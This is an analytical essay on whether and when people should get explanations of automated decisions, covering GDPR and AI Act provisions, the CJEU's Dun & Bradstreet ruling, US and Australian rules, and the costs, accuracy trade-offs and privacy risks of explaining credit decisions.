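*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, by Stefan Buijsman, challenges the critics by their own standard, outcomes. An accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes if a human makes the final decision. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters using a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those using one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Explanations might help people notice when to overrule a system, and some explanations designed for a particular task have done so. But Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds have made little difference in experiments. If an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, the argument from outcomes supports using it.

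### Criteria that nobody can list in advance

Cordasco and Véliz object that a general right to thick explanation would make decisions worse. In their view, self-advocacy requires explanations to be reliable, so that they track the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check them. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover what matters and cannot specify it beforehand.

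An editor who must give each rejected first novelist reasons that an outsider can check may start to choose by length, genre or the sales of similar books, and publish worse novels. If she keeps using her full judgement, her true reasons may be impossible to check, and she may have to give others instead. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar problem in AI. A lender's model might find useful patterns in thousands of transactions, but the lender might have to stop using some of those patterns to give customers explanations they could verify. How much accuracy lenders would lose has to be measured.

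Vredenburgh could reply that general rules leave the model free to decide as before. But Vredenburgh acknowledges that simple rules may describe a complex model inaccurately, which would make the explanation less reliable. The reply is more convincing for a loan than for a novel, because a bank knows it wants people to repay and can state many of its criteria in advance, even if it learned their weights from data.

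Cordasco and Véliz allow thick explanation on grounds such as legality and trust, which need not depend on harm or suspicion. A law can require reasons for every refusal, and Kim and Routledge's argument from trust applies to satisfied customers too. But wanting to stand up for your interests is no longer enough to entitle you to a full explanation.

The Washington teachers are a hard case for both sides. Good teaching is difficult to define, and a city that used only criteria everyone could check might dismiss some good teachers and keep some bad ones. Yet a teacher who loses her job without learning why can't defend herself or do better at her next school. It seems reasonable to accept some loss of accuracy to give her an explanation. A publisher has much less reason to do the same for a rejected novelist, who can send her book to another publisher.

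## What current laws require before a person may ask

Most recent laws on automated decisions require neither proven harm nor grounds for suspicion. They give people a right to information about certain kinds of decision, usually those that software makes with little human help and that seriously affect someone. Under such a law, our applicant can ask for information because a computer refused her a loan, without having to show that her file is wrong or that the refusal made her lose a flat.

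*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal limits on decisions made by computer alone to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from letting a computer alone settle a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended the limits to other automated decisions in 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has contained a version of them since it began to apply in May 2018.

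### A serious decision that no human made

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect her in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has legal effects. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore covers the bank's refusal of our applicant if nobody at the bank took a real part in the decision.

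The European wording does not require the decision to go against the person asking. Suppose a borrower's file contains a stranger's debts, and she gets her loan at too high a rate without suspecting the error. Regulation B does not entitle her to reasons, because American lenders owe them only for adverse action. In Europe she can probably ask how the system assessed her, since a loan contract has legal effects even when the borrower welcomes it.

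The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many more people. In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk simply approves every score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority went into more detail in a draft published for comment in March 2025. According to PPC Land, it argued that a reviewer must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when warranted.

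A bank whose staff genuinely reconsider each application falls outside Article 22, so its applicants lose the explanation that goes with it. This is a problem when the staff can't explain their own refusals. A loan officer may weigh a credit score carefully without knowing how the bureau calculated it. Under the CJEU's ruling in OQ's case, the score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant can then ask the bureau for an explanation, even if a person at the bank signed her refusal letter.

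An applicant may not know whether anyone looked at her application, but Article 15 also entitles her to learn whether an automated decision of this kind exists, so she can ask that first. Her uncertainty therefore matters less than it would under a rule that required suspicion before she could ask.

It is harder to say how significant a decision must be. CK was refused a phone contract that would have cost only €10 a month, yet an Austrian court upheld her right to information about the credit assessment behind the refusal, so the threshold can't be very high. But Rijo notes that Article 22 does not cover most online advertising. If software doesn't show a woman a job advertisement, she will usually have no right to ask why, and she is unlikely to know she missed it.

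Article 22 also allows companies to make such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The CJEU bases much of the right to an explanation on these safeguards.

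### From a description of the system to an explanation

The GDPR requires companies to give people information about automated decisions at two stages. The first is around the time a company collects someone's data, whether from her or from somebody else. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must tell her, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and say what consequences she can expect. Usually no decision has been made yet, so she can get only a description of the system.

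Article 15 entitles her to ask for the same information later, when there may be a decision to explain. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the company normally has a month to answer.

For years, lawyers disputed whether this second stage included the reasons for her own refusal. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, and a recital can help interpret a law but creates no rights on its own. This is largely why Wachter and colleagues denied in 2017 that a right to explanation existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

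The judges began by comparing translations of Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to "useful" information, the Romanian version to "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish versions to something closer to "significant" information. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can suggest either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated all these senses as complementary, so an answer must be both useful and understandable.

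The purpose of the right probably mattered more. The CJEU concluded that people need an explanation before they can properly use their right to contest an automated decision, because they must first understand the reasons for it. This avoids the circularity of rules based on harm or suspicion. Our applicant does not need evidence of a mistake to get an explanation, because the explanation is meant to help her decide whether there was one.

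The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. In our example, the bureau might tell her which facts it scored, how many points she lost for each, and that she would have passed without the missed payments. She could show this to the bank or check it against her own records.

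She would also need to see those records. The judges treated this separately from the explanation. A person checks whether her data are correct by using the general right to a copy of them, which is also in Article 15. A European applicant can therefore demand both a copy of her data and an explanation of the decision.

The words "actually applied" matter because the favourable information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK did not match the assessment used to refuse her. The CJEU said that if she had never received that assessment, she could demand it as part of her own data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it had given her.

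### Trade secrets and CK's long wait

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her the information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15, either by not explaining the logic or by not giving a good enough reason for not doing so.

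That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. When she applied to the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the company had done enough, although the company had given her nothing more since the judgment. CK sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU, which paused the case until it had ruled on SCHUFA.

An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case, because a regulator or court must examine each claim of secrecy. According to the GDPR's preamble, protecting such secrets should not mean that the person is told nothing.

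The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive a list of scores that could reveal other people's data. The same procedure applies to that data, so the regulator or court would look at the list first and decide how much CK could see. This is a sensible compromise, since an official can check whether an explanation is faithful without publishing the formula. But the check happens only if someone disputes the explanation, and most people who receive a plausible letter won't dispute it.

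Enforcement seems to have sped up somewhat. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. But regulators are still working out the details. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened another consultation, on a draft about the right to an explanation.

### Uber's suspended drivers

The same Dutch authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when its software suspected fraud or customers gave them low ratings. Suspensions for suspected fraud were temporary, but those for low ratings could be permanent.

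The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money from rides. It did not need to show that the software had made a mistake about any particular driver. According to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the authority also objected that Uber had not properly told drivers when automated systems made these decisions.

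The process was far too slow for a driver with rent to pay. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the Dutch decision did not come until 17 August 2026. The case had already led to two other fines, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

The latest fine may not be upheld either. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second largest under the GDPR and that Uber plans to appeal. Uber says its policies include human reviews, so an appeal may well depend on the meaning of "solely". According to PPC Land, courts have already annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI and sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

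### Plans to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU data laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace the ban on automated decisions, which has limited exceptions, with a list of conditions under which companies could make them. The Commission's text would also let a company rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it just as well.

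This would make an automated refusal easier to justify but would not by itself remove the right to ask about it. A bank could leave loan applications to software with more confidence, and more applicants might then fall under the explanation rules because no human was involved in the decision.

The change may never happen. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped it. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

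Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft from two of its committees would largely keep the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to agree on its position in February. Until the two sides settle on a final text, Article 22 stays as it is.

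Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission prefers. Since 5 February 2026, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decisions and giving them a way to contest the outcome, so whether a person has these protections still depends on the kind of decision.

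### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right for people whose cases a human decided with help from AI. Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text of Article 86. It applies when a deployer makes a decision on the basis of output from one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, along with many used in recruitment, education, welfare and policing. (Article 86 leaves out the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply.)

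A person can obtain an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree, in a way they themselves "consider" adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

A court can judge objectively whether the bank used a listed system and whether the refusal had a significant effect, but whether the effect was adverse depends on the applicant's own view. The bank therefore cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that she is mistaken about the harm, though it can argue that the decision was too minor or that its software is not on the list.

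She believes the bank marks down her street, and her only evidence is that two friends were refused. Her belief may therefore be enough under Article 86, because the refusal of a significant loan meets the objective test and she considers that it affects her right not to suffer discrimination. Someone equally upset about the order in which a shopping site displays shoes has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the display order fails the objective test.

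The subjective test can also exclude people with a real problem. The borrower who pays too much because of a stranger's debts, but is pleased with her loan, does not consider the decision adverse, so she would have no right under Article 86 until she did. It is also unclear whether the wording about what people "consider" applies to every decision the article covers or only to those that affect people significantly without having legal effects.

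A lost deposit would not obviously qualify either, since the list of health, safety and fundamental rights does not include money. In practice she could probably describe a refusal as a threat to equal treatment or to the protection of her data, and the article does not require her to prove it.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the bank's software refused the applicant without human involvement, or if the bureau's score effectively decided the outcome, she can use the GDPR. The AI Act matters most when a loan officer considered an AI system's output alongside other evidence and made her own decision. The applicant then has to ask the bank, because it is the deployer, even though the bureau may understand the score better.

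She might still get less than the GDPR would give her. "Main elements of the decision" suggests a list of important factors, and the article doesn't require a counterfactual explanation or set a deadline for the answer. The Act also covers only AI, while the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data. If the bureau's staff wrote its points table by hand, the software that adds up the points may not count as AI.

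### When Article 86 takes effect

Shortly before the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which delayed parts of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the general date stayed the same but the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III moved to 2 December 2027.

The new regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the right it grants seems to have started in August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk until sixteen months after that date.

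A lawyer for our applicant would argue that she can use Article 86 now. The legislators reviewed the timetable in detail and did not change the date for this article, and Annex III already lists credit scoring. A court should also be reluctant to hold that a right formally in force has no practical effect.

The bank's lawyer would reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the list has no effect until the classification rules apply. Those rules also let a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk, and it would be odd for the bank to owe explanations before anyone could use that exception. The bank would also need information from the provider to give a good answer, and the provider's duties to supply it have also been delayed.

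The bank's argument looks somewhat stronger, because the article says "high-risk AI system" and not just "system listed in Annex III". But the point is arguable enough that a careful lender would not want to become the test case. Such a lender would lose little by answering requests now, at least briefly.

Even after December 2027, the Act will generally not cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bureau that keeps an old model unchanged may therefore stay outside Article 86 for as long as it uses that model, which gives it a reason not to improve it. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum puts in August 2030.

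### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply with the main duties from 1 January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in "significant decisions" about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A decision with a human reviewer falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

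California's rules require a company to tell people why it is using automated decision-making technology and how it works before using it on them. People can often opt out, but a company need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. After using the technology, the company must explain in plain language, on request, what logic it applied to the person's data, what the outcome was and how it used the software's output. It can leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court, which the CJEU requires.

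None of this requires an adverse decision, much less a harmful one. But the rules would help our applicant less than the word "lending" suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts most of the personal information that federal financial privacy law governs, along with much of what credit bureaus do. If she applied to an ordinary bank in Los Angeles, she would mostly have to rely on the older federal law that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The California rules could help a tenant or job applicant more.

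Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The new statute applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences consequential decisions, including those about credit, housing and jobs. It can therefore cover cases in which a human made the final choice, which California's rules often would not.

A company in Colorado must tell people that it uses such technology. If the outcome is adverse, it must also describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and people can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. The person does not have to request the first description, so the requirement is closer to explanation by default. How much the descriptions will contain depends partly on rules from the state's attorney general.

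Colorado's law, like Regulation B, requires an explanation after an adverse outcome, but it covers a wider range of decisions. Companies don't have to explain approvals, and a refused applicant gets an explanation without having to know that she can ask for one. Both laws can also miss people who are approved on worse terms. A tenant who gets a flat but pays a larger deposit because of someone else's debts will receive an explanation only if the law treats the larger deposit as an adverse outcome.

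### Australia's privacy policies

Australia imposes the lightest duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, whether the effect is good or bad.

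The policy must list the kinds of personal information that such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they only help to make. Anyone can read this before applying for anything, without having to ask. The new duty does not entitle a person to an explanation of her own case.

A bank could satisfy this requirement by stating that its software uses credit reports and income data to decide loan applications. That might prompt our applicant to check her credit report first, but she would not learn that missed payments count for more than a recent move.

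The income-averaging scheme, which sent debt notices to Australians who had claimed benefits, shows the limits of this approach. A privacy policy could have disclosed that a program used tax and benefit records to detect overpayments, but it would not have had to disclose the averaging, which people needed to know about to see what was wrong. Still, a campaigner who reads such a policy knows which system to investigate, and a regulator can ask about it before anyone complains.

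### The triggers side by side

The table compares these laws with the two older approaches, the American credit rules and European product liability. Only product liability requires a claim of actual damage.

| Law | What must be true | Who must act | What the person gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Organisation that controls the data | Description of the system, without asking | May 2018 |
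| GDPR, Article 15 | Such a decision concerns her, and she asks | Organisation that controls the data, including a credit bureau if lenders draw strongly on its score | Explanation of how the system used her data and reached the result | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A listed high-risk system contributed to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, which she considers adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading |
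| California's rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Business using the software | Notice beforehand; explanation of the logic and outcome on request | January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Software materially influences a consequential decision; for an explanation, the outcome is also adverse | Deployer | Notice; then a description of the decision and the software's part in it | January 2027 |
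| Australia's Privacy Act | A program makes or substantially helps to make a decision likely to affect someone significantly | Organisation using the program | General statement in a privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |
| Regulation B (US) | A lender takes adverse action on credit | Lender | Principal reasons, or notice that she can ask for them | 1970s |
| EU product liability | She makes a plausible claim that a defective product caused certain kinds of damage | Manufacturer, if a court orders it | Relevant evidence | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |

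## What it costs to make explanations a default

A loan officer who turned our applicant down in March can usually still explain why in November, even without having expected the question. Software can do this only if someone built it to. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions, and that engineers often see this as an advantage because deleting data saves space and protects privacy. A bank can therefore wait until someone asks before judging whether a loan officer's decision is worth the effort of explaining, but it has to make that choice for software when it designs the system.

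A rule that requires an explanation only after harm has occurred therefore saves less than it seems to. Suppose our applicant loses her deposit and complains eight months after the refusal. The bank can answer her only if it kept the facts it used in March. Since it could not have known then which refusals would lead to complaints, it would have had to keep the same facts about every applicant. Under this rule, the bank avoids writing explanations that nobody asks for, but it still has to pay for records and tools in advance.

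### Four duties

A law could impose any of four duties on the bank, each of which builds on the one before:

- Keep a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, system version and output from which someone can later reconstruct a decision.
- Be able to explain, which also takes tools or staff that can turn a record into an understandable account.
- Explain on request, which adds the work of checking who is asking, finding the record, and writing and sending an answer.
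- Explain every decision, which adds an answer for everyone who would never have asked.

Each added duty to explain normally raises the total cost, but it may not raise the cost per explanation. If a clerk has to look up an old case by hand, one answer could cost more than hundreds of letters that software fills in at the time of refusal.

### What a useful record holds

Our applicant's record should show her two missed payments, her eight months at her address and her two-year-old bank account, with the source of each entry. It should also show which version of the points table the bureau used, her score of 570, the bank's pass mark that day, and whether an employee reviewed the result. The entries have to stay as they were in March. If the bureau finds in April that the missed payments belong to another woman and overwrites the file to remove them, nobody can show later why the bank refused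 our applicant.

Ordinary business software often records less than this. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. Several suppliers may each hold part of this evidence. They also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

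Storing the records needed to explain loan decisions is rarely the main expense. If each record took up five kilobytes, a million applications would need five gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Storage can be a bigger expense for self-driving cars, because camera footage takes up far more space. Getting suppliers to keep old versions of their models, or to record them at all, is harder than storing loan records.

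Even a complete record may not be enough to answer a question that nobody foresaw. If a court asks a loan officer whether age played a part in a refusal, the officer can at least think back. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that engineers cannot find out which of a system's inputs stand in for age if nobody recorded people's ages. To answer, the bank might have to collect sensitive information that it would rather not hold, and then stop its staff from using it in decisions.

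### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, under Article 18. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027 with the other high-risk requirements.

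The Act is much less specific about what the logs must contain. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Logs of a credit scoring system have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. A provider could arguably meet that standard without keeping enough to reconstruct the decision to refuse a particular applicant.

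Six months is also short. Regulation B makes American lenders keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after they notify the applicant. Even that would have been too short for the Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits in 2014 and requested their files in 2019. But a bank that keeps everyone's financial details for ten years has more for a thief to steal.

### Engineering and computing

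If the bureau uses a points table, explaining a score costs almost nothing, since the points are the explanation. A complicated model needs extra software to work out how much each input mattered.

One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from a joint effort. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when the program adds it to every possible combination of the other factors. There are 4,096 combinations for 12 factors, the number in SCHUFA's new score, and more than a million trillion trillion for 100. Programs therefore sample the combinations or use shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. This makes the method practical for loans, but sampling gives an approximation.

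Some inputs also need translating into everyday terms. A model may take in thousands of bank transactions, but the applicant needs to hear something like "your income is irregular". Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that engineers generally have to train a system to make such translations, using many examples that pair the raw data with the matching term. This is fairly straightforward if a law lists the terms in advance and much harder if lawyers choose them after a dispute has begun.

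They suggest treating the software that explains decisions as separate from the software that makes them, so that specialist companies could sell the explanation software and regulators could test it. A regulator could then require explanations to match the system in a certain proportion of cases, and leave room for more complex reasoning in the rest. But they had little data in 2017 on what this would cost.

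### California's estimate

In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated for California's privacy agency what an early draft of the state's rules for automated decisions would cost. They assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, each business would spend $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

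The estimated cost for the first year was $835 million. The number of businesses using automated decision technology was not known, so this figure is the average of three totals, which assume that a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law used it. Later years were expected to cost between $125 million and $250 million.

Explanations account for only part of this estimate, which also covers notices before a business uses the technology, ways for people to opt out, and checks on tools that profile people by physical or biological traits. It leaves out work that existing laws already required. The hours are largely the economists' judgement, based on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. CalChamber (2025), which lobbies for the state's businesses, promoted a report by other economists who thought the agency had drastically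 underestimated the costs of the whole package. CalChamber has an interest in high figures because its members would have to pay, but the agency's figures are uncertain enough that CalChamber could be right.

The agency then narrowed the rules, and the final version excludes software that only assists human judgement. *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, reports a projected saving of 83% on this part of the package. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) puts the remaining cost at $447.7 million over ten years for 5,233 businesses, or roughly $8,600 a year each.

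Nearly all of the saving seems to come from exempting businesses rather than from lower costs for those that still have to explain their decisions. At the earlier draft's average of about $27,300 each, the 5,233 businesses still covered would pay $143 million in the first year, 83% less than $835 million.

The agency also removed a duty that would have brought the rules closer to explanation by default. Under the earlier draft, a business that used the technology to make an adverse significant decision would have had to tell the person within 15 days that she could ask for information about it. The agency dropped this requirement to reduce the number of notices, since people would still get a notice before the business used the technology. But an applicant who has just been refused a flat is much more likely to read about her right to an explanation than one who is still filling in the form.

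The agency predicts $282 billion in benefits over ten years for the whole package, all from a reduction in cybercrime that it credits to the rules on security audits and risk assessments. It puts no monetary value on explanations, so a legislator can learn roughly what these rules cost but not whether the explanations are worth the expense.

### What American lenders spend

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Regulation B alongside the CFPB, estimated in 2024 that the lenders it oversees spend 3.88 million hours a year complying with the rule, at a labour cost of $159 million. These lenders include car dealers, mortgage companies and state-chartered credit unions, but generally not banks. Record-keeping accounts for $32.8 million of the total, and disclosures and reporting for $126.2 million. The figures cover every duty under Regulation B, including new reporting on loans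 to small businesses, so refusal letters alone cost less.

An earlier FTC notice on rules now written mostly by the CFPB shows how FTC staff arrived at such figures. They believed lenders would keep the records anyway, so they counted only the effort of making sure the records weren't discarded too soon. They also judged that sending disclosures in individual transactions generally costs much less than setting up and monitoring the system that produces them. If so, a lender that can already explain its refusals saves fairly little by explaining them only when people ask.

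Some bankers doubt the official figures. *Checking Out Regulatory Math*, a column in the trade magazine Banking Exchange, discusses an estimate by another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, that Regulation B's reporting and records take each bank about 135 hours a year. The columnist thinks the regulator allowed far too few minutes for each task, but calls this analysis unscientific. Even three times that figure would be about a fifth of one employee's working year.

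### Small firms

Most of these costs are fixed, so the cost per decision is highest for firms that make few decisions. A lender that spends $27,300 to set up its system adds about 27 cents to the cost of each decision if it makes 100,000 of them, and about $55 if it makes 500. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows a similar pattern for its whole package of regulations, with continuing costs of $16,377 a year for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one.

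Doshi-Velez and colleagues fear that such costs could put smaller companies at a disadvantage, or push them towards worse models that are easy to explain. Lawmakers often respond with concessions. Regulation B lets the smallest lenders give their reasons orally, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's measures to support innovation now focus on "small mid-cap enterprises" as well as smaller firms. The trouble with a full exemption is that our applicant can lose her flat just as easily when a small lender refuses her as when a large bank does. It would be better to let small lenders pass on an explanation from the bureau, provided that they can add their own reasons.

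### Accuracy

A bank may also have to give up some accuracy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry that a requirement to explain could rule out a better model because nobody can reduce it to factors that people understand. (Cordasco and Véliz raise a similar objection for decisions whose criteria nobody can list in advance.)

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that complicated models often predict no better than simple ones when the data are well organised and each feature is meaningful, as in lending. Designers who can understand a model are also more likely to notice errors in its data, and correcting those errors can make the model more accurate. In one of Rudin's examples, three short rules about age, sex and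 previous offences predicted new arrests in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, Northpointe's secret algorithm.

Comparisons on credit data give mixed evidence on whether simple models are less accurate than complicated ones. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain models trained on home equity loans. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) report that the simple and complicated models they tried on the competition's data differed in accuracy by less than 1%. But in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets, and several did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method that lenders can turn into a points table.

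These results are compatible because logistic regression is not the only interpretable model, and there are fewer patterns for a complicated model to find in a couple of dozen tidy features than in thousands of raw transactions. A lender should therefore have to test both interpretable and complicated models on its own data before it claims that explaining its decisions would make them worse.

A drop of one percentage point in accuracy means ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system if people can verify that it does not discriminate. The bank could instead keep its complicated model and add separate software to explain it. That would not reduce accuracy, but the explanation might not match what the model did.

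### Trade secrets and personal data

One explanation need not reveal much, since a tester can produce it without seeing inside the system, but thousands of them are a greater threat to secrecy. If every letter listed the points for each factor, a competitor who collected a few dozen letters could rebuild most of the bureau's table.

Complicated models can leak in this way too. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) examines explanations that show how sensitive a result is to small changes in each input. Copying a model from these explanations took far fewer queries than copying it from predictions alone. A lender can reduce the risk by naming the main factors in order and leaving out exact weights, which is roughly what Regulation B requires. California goes further, with exceptions for trade secrets and for certain information about security,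 fraud prevention and safety. Our applicant learns less as such exceptions get broader.

Explanations can also expose other people. If the bank told our applicant exactly why her colleague got a loan and she did not, it would reveal that the colleague had missed two payments as well. Explanations may also reveal whose data trained a model. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* and found that some common types of explanation leaked a significant amount of this information to an attacker. If a lender had trained a model only on people who had gone bankrupt, for instance, identifying someone in the training data would reveal their bankruptcy.

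### Gaming and defensible choices

When a lender explains every decision, its criteria soon become common knowledge, and some people will meet them without becoming better borrowers. In the United States, companies have sold people with poor credit a place as an "authorised user" on a stranger's old, well-managed credit card, which could raise their scores. Our bureau gives 35 points for a long-held bank account, which might encourage a similar trade.

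Secrecy is a weak defence, though, because people who sell such tricks work to find out which ones succeed. The bureau could instead rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as years of on-time payments.

Having to explain also changes what decision-makers choose. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect some of them to reject the best option for one that is easier to defend in court. Suppose the bank finds that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. Under Regulation B, if it doesn't want to tell customers that they applied too late at night, it has to drop the factor, which may make its predictions slightly worse. Some of this pressure is welcome. A bank that would be ashamed to admit using a factor may have a good reason not to use it, for example if the factor mostly picks out nurses and cleaners who work night shifts.

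### Explanations from language models

Language models can now draft a clear letter in seconds, translate it and answer follow-up questions. The FTC priced clerical work at $22 an hour, so a letter that takes a clerk ten minutes costs about $3.70. A model can write one for a small fraction of that. It can also write much of the code for an explanation system, so California's estimate of 240 to 360 hours of developer time could be too high.

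Language models make it much cheaper to explain every decision instead of only explaining on request, but they help less with the earlier duties, such as keeping records. A model that receives only "score 570, refused" cannot recover a points table that nobody saved. It may produce a plausible reason anyway, so the bank has to give it the true factors and check what it writes. The risks to secrecy and privacy may even grow, because a customer who can ask unlimited questions can learn more than she could from one letter.

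AI writing tools also make explanations easier to request. If applicants can have an AI assistant request an explanation from every company that has refused them, firms that planned for a handful of requests may get thousands. Some may then find it cheaper to explain by default.

Records cost more to keep if a language model makes the decision itself. As Piernot notes, the instructions, the retrieved documents and the exact model version can all affect the result, and the supplier may control some of these. A bank that rents such a model might not be able to rerun our applicant's case a year later, while the bureau could recalculate a points score with pen and paper.

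### Toasters and loans

No single default would suit every system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a toaster that judges when bread is ready. If it had to explain its decisions, the manufacturer might drop the feature because of the engineering work or the legal risk, and the owner can see that the toast is burnt without an explanation. A few dollars for an explanation are easier to justify for a loan, because more money is at stake and the applicant can't see what went wrong.

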